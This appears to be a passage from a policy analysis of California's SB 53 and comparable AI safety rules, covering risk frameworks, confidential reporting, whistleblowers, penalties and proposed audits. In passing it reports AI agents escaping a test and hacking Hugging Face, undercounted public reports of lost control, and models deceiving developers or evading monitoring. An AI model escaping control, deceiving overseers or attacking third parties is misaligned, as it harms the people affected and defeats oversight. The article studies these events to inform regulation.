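- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
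- escaped the control of its developer or user

A thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would probably not qualify as a catastrophic risk, because no single incident is large enough. The law also sets no minimum probability for a risk to be "material". A 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion loss has an expected cost of $10 million a year, which most people would call material. If the yearly chance is one in a million, the expected cost is $1,000 a year, and a company could reasonably ignore it. Developers have to decide where between these two probabilities the law begins to apply.

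### What a developer has to publish

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including the capabilities it treats as dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from models it uses internally. The bill sets no particular standard for any of them, as a California State Assembly analysis notes. A company could presumably write that it hires outside assessors when it sees fit, and then follow its framework without ever hiring any.

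The state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, so a cautious lawyer would advise making few firm promises. But the company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, so readers can at least see when it weakens a promise.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report, so Anthropic probably met the requirement with its card for Claude Opus 5, in which it rated misalignment risk "very low". A company doesn't have to report on models it keeps for its own use, so Anthropic had no duty under this rule to publish anything about Model 2, the unreleased system whose risks it said it was less confident in assessing.

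Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. But SB 53 doesn't require anyone to compare the redacted version with the full one. When METR voluntarily made this comparison for Anthropic, it found that one passage labelled as intellectual property contained none.

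### What the state receives in confidence

A separate provision of SB 53 requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The developer must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a confidential online portal for these summaries. The law exempts the summaries from public-records requests and limits access to staff who need to see them.

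Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* praises the summaries, together with yearly updates and incident reports, as "a continuous feedback loop". That seems optimistic, because the law requires the emergency office to review incident reports but not risk summaries. The yearly report the office must produce from 2027 also covers only incidents. The office could therefore leave a company's alarming assessment unread without breaking the law.

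### False statements and penalties

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements by a developer about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A false statement must meet both conditions to be exempt, so the ban covers sincere but unreasonable claims as well as lies. NASA's managers may have believed that a Shuttle engine would fail once in 100,000 flights, but their own engineers estimated 1 in 300. Under a similar rule, a court could have asked whether the managers' belief was reasonable.

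The ban is hard to apply when a company rates a risk in words instead of numbers. A prosecutor who had an internal memo with a risk estimate of 1% could probably show that a public figure of 1 in 100,000 was false. But if the company had said only that the risk was "low", it could reply that 1% is low.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so even if it were sure to be fined, the fine would cost it far less than delaying a popular product by a day. Bad publicity may deter it more than the fine. The penalties apply only to large developers, although the ban on false statements also covers smaller ones.

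### Which employees can report a problem

SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or managers with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with their directors every quarter. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove that it would have acted the same way without the report.

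These whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) calls this definition "unprecedented" and notes that it leaves out contractors, consultants and outside auditors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) blames late amendments for narrowing the definition. Other employees can still report violations under the state's general whistleblower law, but that law helps less when a company's conduct is dangerous but legal.

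Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic before he resigned, probably would not have qualified for the law's protection. He also gave his warning on X, and the law doesn't protect disclosures to the public. It doesn't protect disclosures to outside evaluators either, so an employee who wants to report a worrying internal estimate may be safer telling the attorney general than an embedded evaluator.

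### The first year of SB 53

Large developers now publish frameworks and risk summaries, but nobody outside the government can tell how many confidential assessments they have filed or what was in them. The attorney general does not appear to have collected a penalty under SB 53 so far.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the state said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). An incident is reportable only if it involves death, injury or catastrophic damage, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test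 designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the hack. The suit rests on California's law against unfair and fraudulent business practices and on public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state's most relevant allegation for self-reporting is that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of failing to give detailed information on dozens of incidents.

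No court has tested these claims. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If the figures are right, people who relied on OpenAI's public reports knew of only about a third of the incidents (27 of 80). That doesn't prove concealment, because a private list that includes minor escapes will be longer than a public list of serious ones.

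The state may have chosen the unfair-practices law because it lets a judge order OpenAI to change its operations, while SB 53 provides only for a fine. The fines under the unfair-practices law are smaller, at up to $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), though courts can count violations in other ways that would make the total much higher.

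### Europe, New York, Illinois and the White House

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act presumes that a model can pose these risks if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Anthropic and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused and so has to show that it complies in another way.

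Developers who follow the code estimate the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. They can express the result as a number or as a word such as "moderate". Before putting a model on the market, they normally send the EU's AI Office the full text of a model report, which contains their risk analysis and their reasons for considering the risk acceptable, including the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The public gets at most a summary of the report.

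The code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test the model. A developer can skip this if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Developers could use the second exception routinely while qualified evaluators are so scarce. The code asks developers to estimate when their models will reach the next level of danger the developers have defined. Of all these rules, this one comes closest to requiring a forecast of future models' risks, which Anthropic's ratings lack.

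Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with €50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is €1.5 billion.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments brought it very close to SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a serious incident, and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations. The state is setting up an office inside its financial regulator to oversee the law.

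Illinois went further with SB 315, the first US law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The audits are annual and start in 2028. A company with a weak framework can pass easily if auditors check only that it followed that framework. If the company also picks and pays the auditor, the law will repeat the arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat.

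The federal government has chosen a voluntary agreement over a law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A company that breaks the accord could still face legal trouble if it has told customers that it complies, since a false safety claim can break consumer-protection law. Bonta makes an accusation of that kind in his suit against OpenAI.

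### One estimate under five sets of rules

Suppose a developer's safety team writes a memo about a powerful model that the company uses internally. The team estimates a 1% chance that, over the next year, the model will escape the company's control and cause more than $1 billion in damage.

| Rules | Must the company estimate a probability? | Does an authority receive the estimate? | Does the public see it? | Does an outsider check it? |
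|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, but it must assess the risk somehow | Perhaps, in a summary | No, unless the company releases the model | No |
| EU code of practice | Yes, but words will do | Yes, once the model is on the market | At most in a summary | Partly, because outsiders test the model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not | Perhaps, in a summary | Probably not | No |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Probably not | Perhaps, in a summary | Probably not | Possibly, from 2028 |
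| White House accord | No | No | No | Possibly, by the company's auditor |

In California, the company first has to decide whether the memo is an "assessment". If managers commissioned it under the process in the company's framework, it clearly is one. If three employees wrote it on their own initiative, the company could call it their personal opinion and leave it out of the quarterly summary.

Even if the memo counts, the state gets only a summary of it, and SB 53 doesn't require the summary to include the figure. A summary that called the risk "very low" and left out the 1% might well be misleading. But the attorney general would need to see the memo to know that, and would probably learn of the memo only from a whistleblower or an investigation.

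If the company released the model in California, it would have to publish a summary of the assessments made under its framework, but it could describe the 1% estimate in words. In Europe, the estimate would go into the model report, but the company could change "1%" to "unlikely" before sending it. The EU's rules mainly concern models that companies put on the market, so a model kept inside the company might never require a report. California's SB 53 handles that case better because it explicitly covers internal use.

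### Would companies stop making estimates?

A duty to report "any assessment" could discourage companies from making assessments, or at least from writing down numbers. Suppose a developer thinks an internal estimate would be worth $5 million in better planning, but has a 20% chance of being embarrassing. If publishing an embarrassing result would cost $100 million in lost sales and lawsuits, the expected cost is $20 million, and the company is better off not making the estimate. If the estimate goes only to a regulator and an embarrassing result would cost $10 million, the expected cost is $2 million, and the estimate is worth making.

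This is a decent argument for California's public-records exemption. But the exemption probably wouldn't stop a court from ordering a company to hand over the underlying memo in a lawsuit, so a lawyer might still advise the safety team to avoid numbers.

NASA's abandoned Apollo study shows that fear of disclosure can suppress a risk estimate, but no law required NASA to publish the study, so an operator can have this fear without a disclosure law. Anthropic was already rating its models' risk in words rather than numbers in October 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so the law can't have caused the lack of numbers.

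Regulators can avoid much of the problem by requiring the estimate itself, as the US nuclear regulator nearly did in 1988. SB 53 has a similar but weaker requirement, under which a company must describe in its framework how it assesses the risk from internal use and then follow that framework. A company would violate the law by skipping the assessment, but not by leaving probabilities out of it.

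If AI developers had to report numerical estimates, they would gain from low figures, as banks do, and there would be far fewer disasters to check the figures against. Still, a figure that is somewhat too low is probably more useful than none, because outsiders can compare it with other developers' figures and ask why it changed. A rule could also require companies to report the range of estimates among their safety staff, which would be harder for managers to skew than a single official figure.

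### Secrecy, cost and early lock-in

Developers' best argument against wider disclosure is that some of the evidence is dangerous. A detailed account of how a model got past its monitoring could help someone repeat the attack. A published method for speeding up AI research could help rivals join a race. Anthropic made this second argument when it redacted METR's November assessment. The danger is a good reason to keep some passages from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep them from a regulator. The state has to store such reports safely, since a file describing the weaknesses of every large developer would attract hackers.

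Cost matters most to companies just above the threshold. *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a newsletter article from AI Central, argues that audits and embedded evaluators favour the biggest labs, which can afford them. A $5 million audit would cost a company earning $500 million 1% of its revenue, but one earning $50 billion only 0.01%. However, SB 53 already spares smaller companies most of its duties, and a company that can train a frontier model can probably afford an audit.

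The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with compulsory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer and colleagues likewise warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, though they also say that delay can leave society vulnerable. Anthropic's experience supports the worry about early rules. Opus 5 beat nearly all the thresholds in the company's old set of research tasks, so a law that had made those tasks the official test would now require companies to run a test that provides almost no information.

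Lawmakers can require independent audits without writing a specific test into law. The state could appoint the auditors and let them decide how to test, so the rule would stay useful as tests changed. SB 53 also provides a way to update its thresholds, by requiring the California Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year. The department already invites suggestions on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page about who should count as a frontier developer.

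Critics of the current system mainly object that companies assess their own risks. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) writes that developers largely decide how to test their models, how much danger is acceptable and what to tell outsiders. According to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce the law. The law's first year largely fits that description, because the state's case against OpenAI followed a hack that Hugging Face and OpenAI had already made public.

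Some of the people shaping these rules have conflicts of interest too. Contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and the California emergency office that receives the reports. This is hard to avoid because few people understand the subject, and the study does call for stronger verification.

### California's next steps

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its law by requiring that models be monitored, during both training and testing, for conduct that could breach a third party's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company had opposed the state's efforts to regulate AI in 2024.

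Newsom signed two bills in September that begin to establish an AI auditing profession. Random Lengths News describes SB 813 as a framework for "independent verification organizations" that can assess the safety of AI models. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Two months after he signed them, Newsom's advisers proposed requiring developers to hire an auditor, which suggests that neither bill does so.

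Their recommendations, which Newsom presented on November 18, would change SB 53 considerably. The state would write minimum safety standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training and release. Auditors would give regulators their findings unredacted, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. In the case of the invented memo, an outside auditor would have the authority to question the 1% estimate and a duty to tell the state about it.

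CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists several other proposals. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours and report more kinds of incident. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. Companies would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could limit that automation. Officials could order a model shut down immediately if they had strong evidence of an imminent catastrophe, although the developer could challenge the order in court.

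The advisers' most important proposal for conflicts of interest, and one of their most tentative, is that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors instead of letting developers hire them. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs keep working with them. Assignment would relieve much of that pressure. But Gujarat's reform combined assignment with central payment and repeat measurements, while under the California proposal developers would apparently still pay the auditors.

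None of this is binding until the legislature acts, and members can introduce new bills from December 7. Anthropic said it was encouraged that the advisers had advanced the discussion of independent evaluation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", but that promise does not specify who will choose the auditors.
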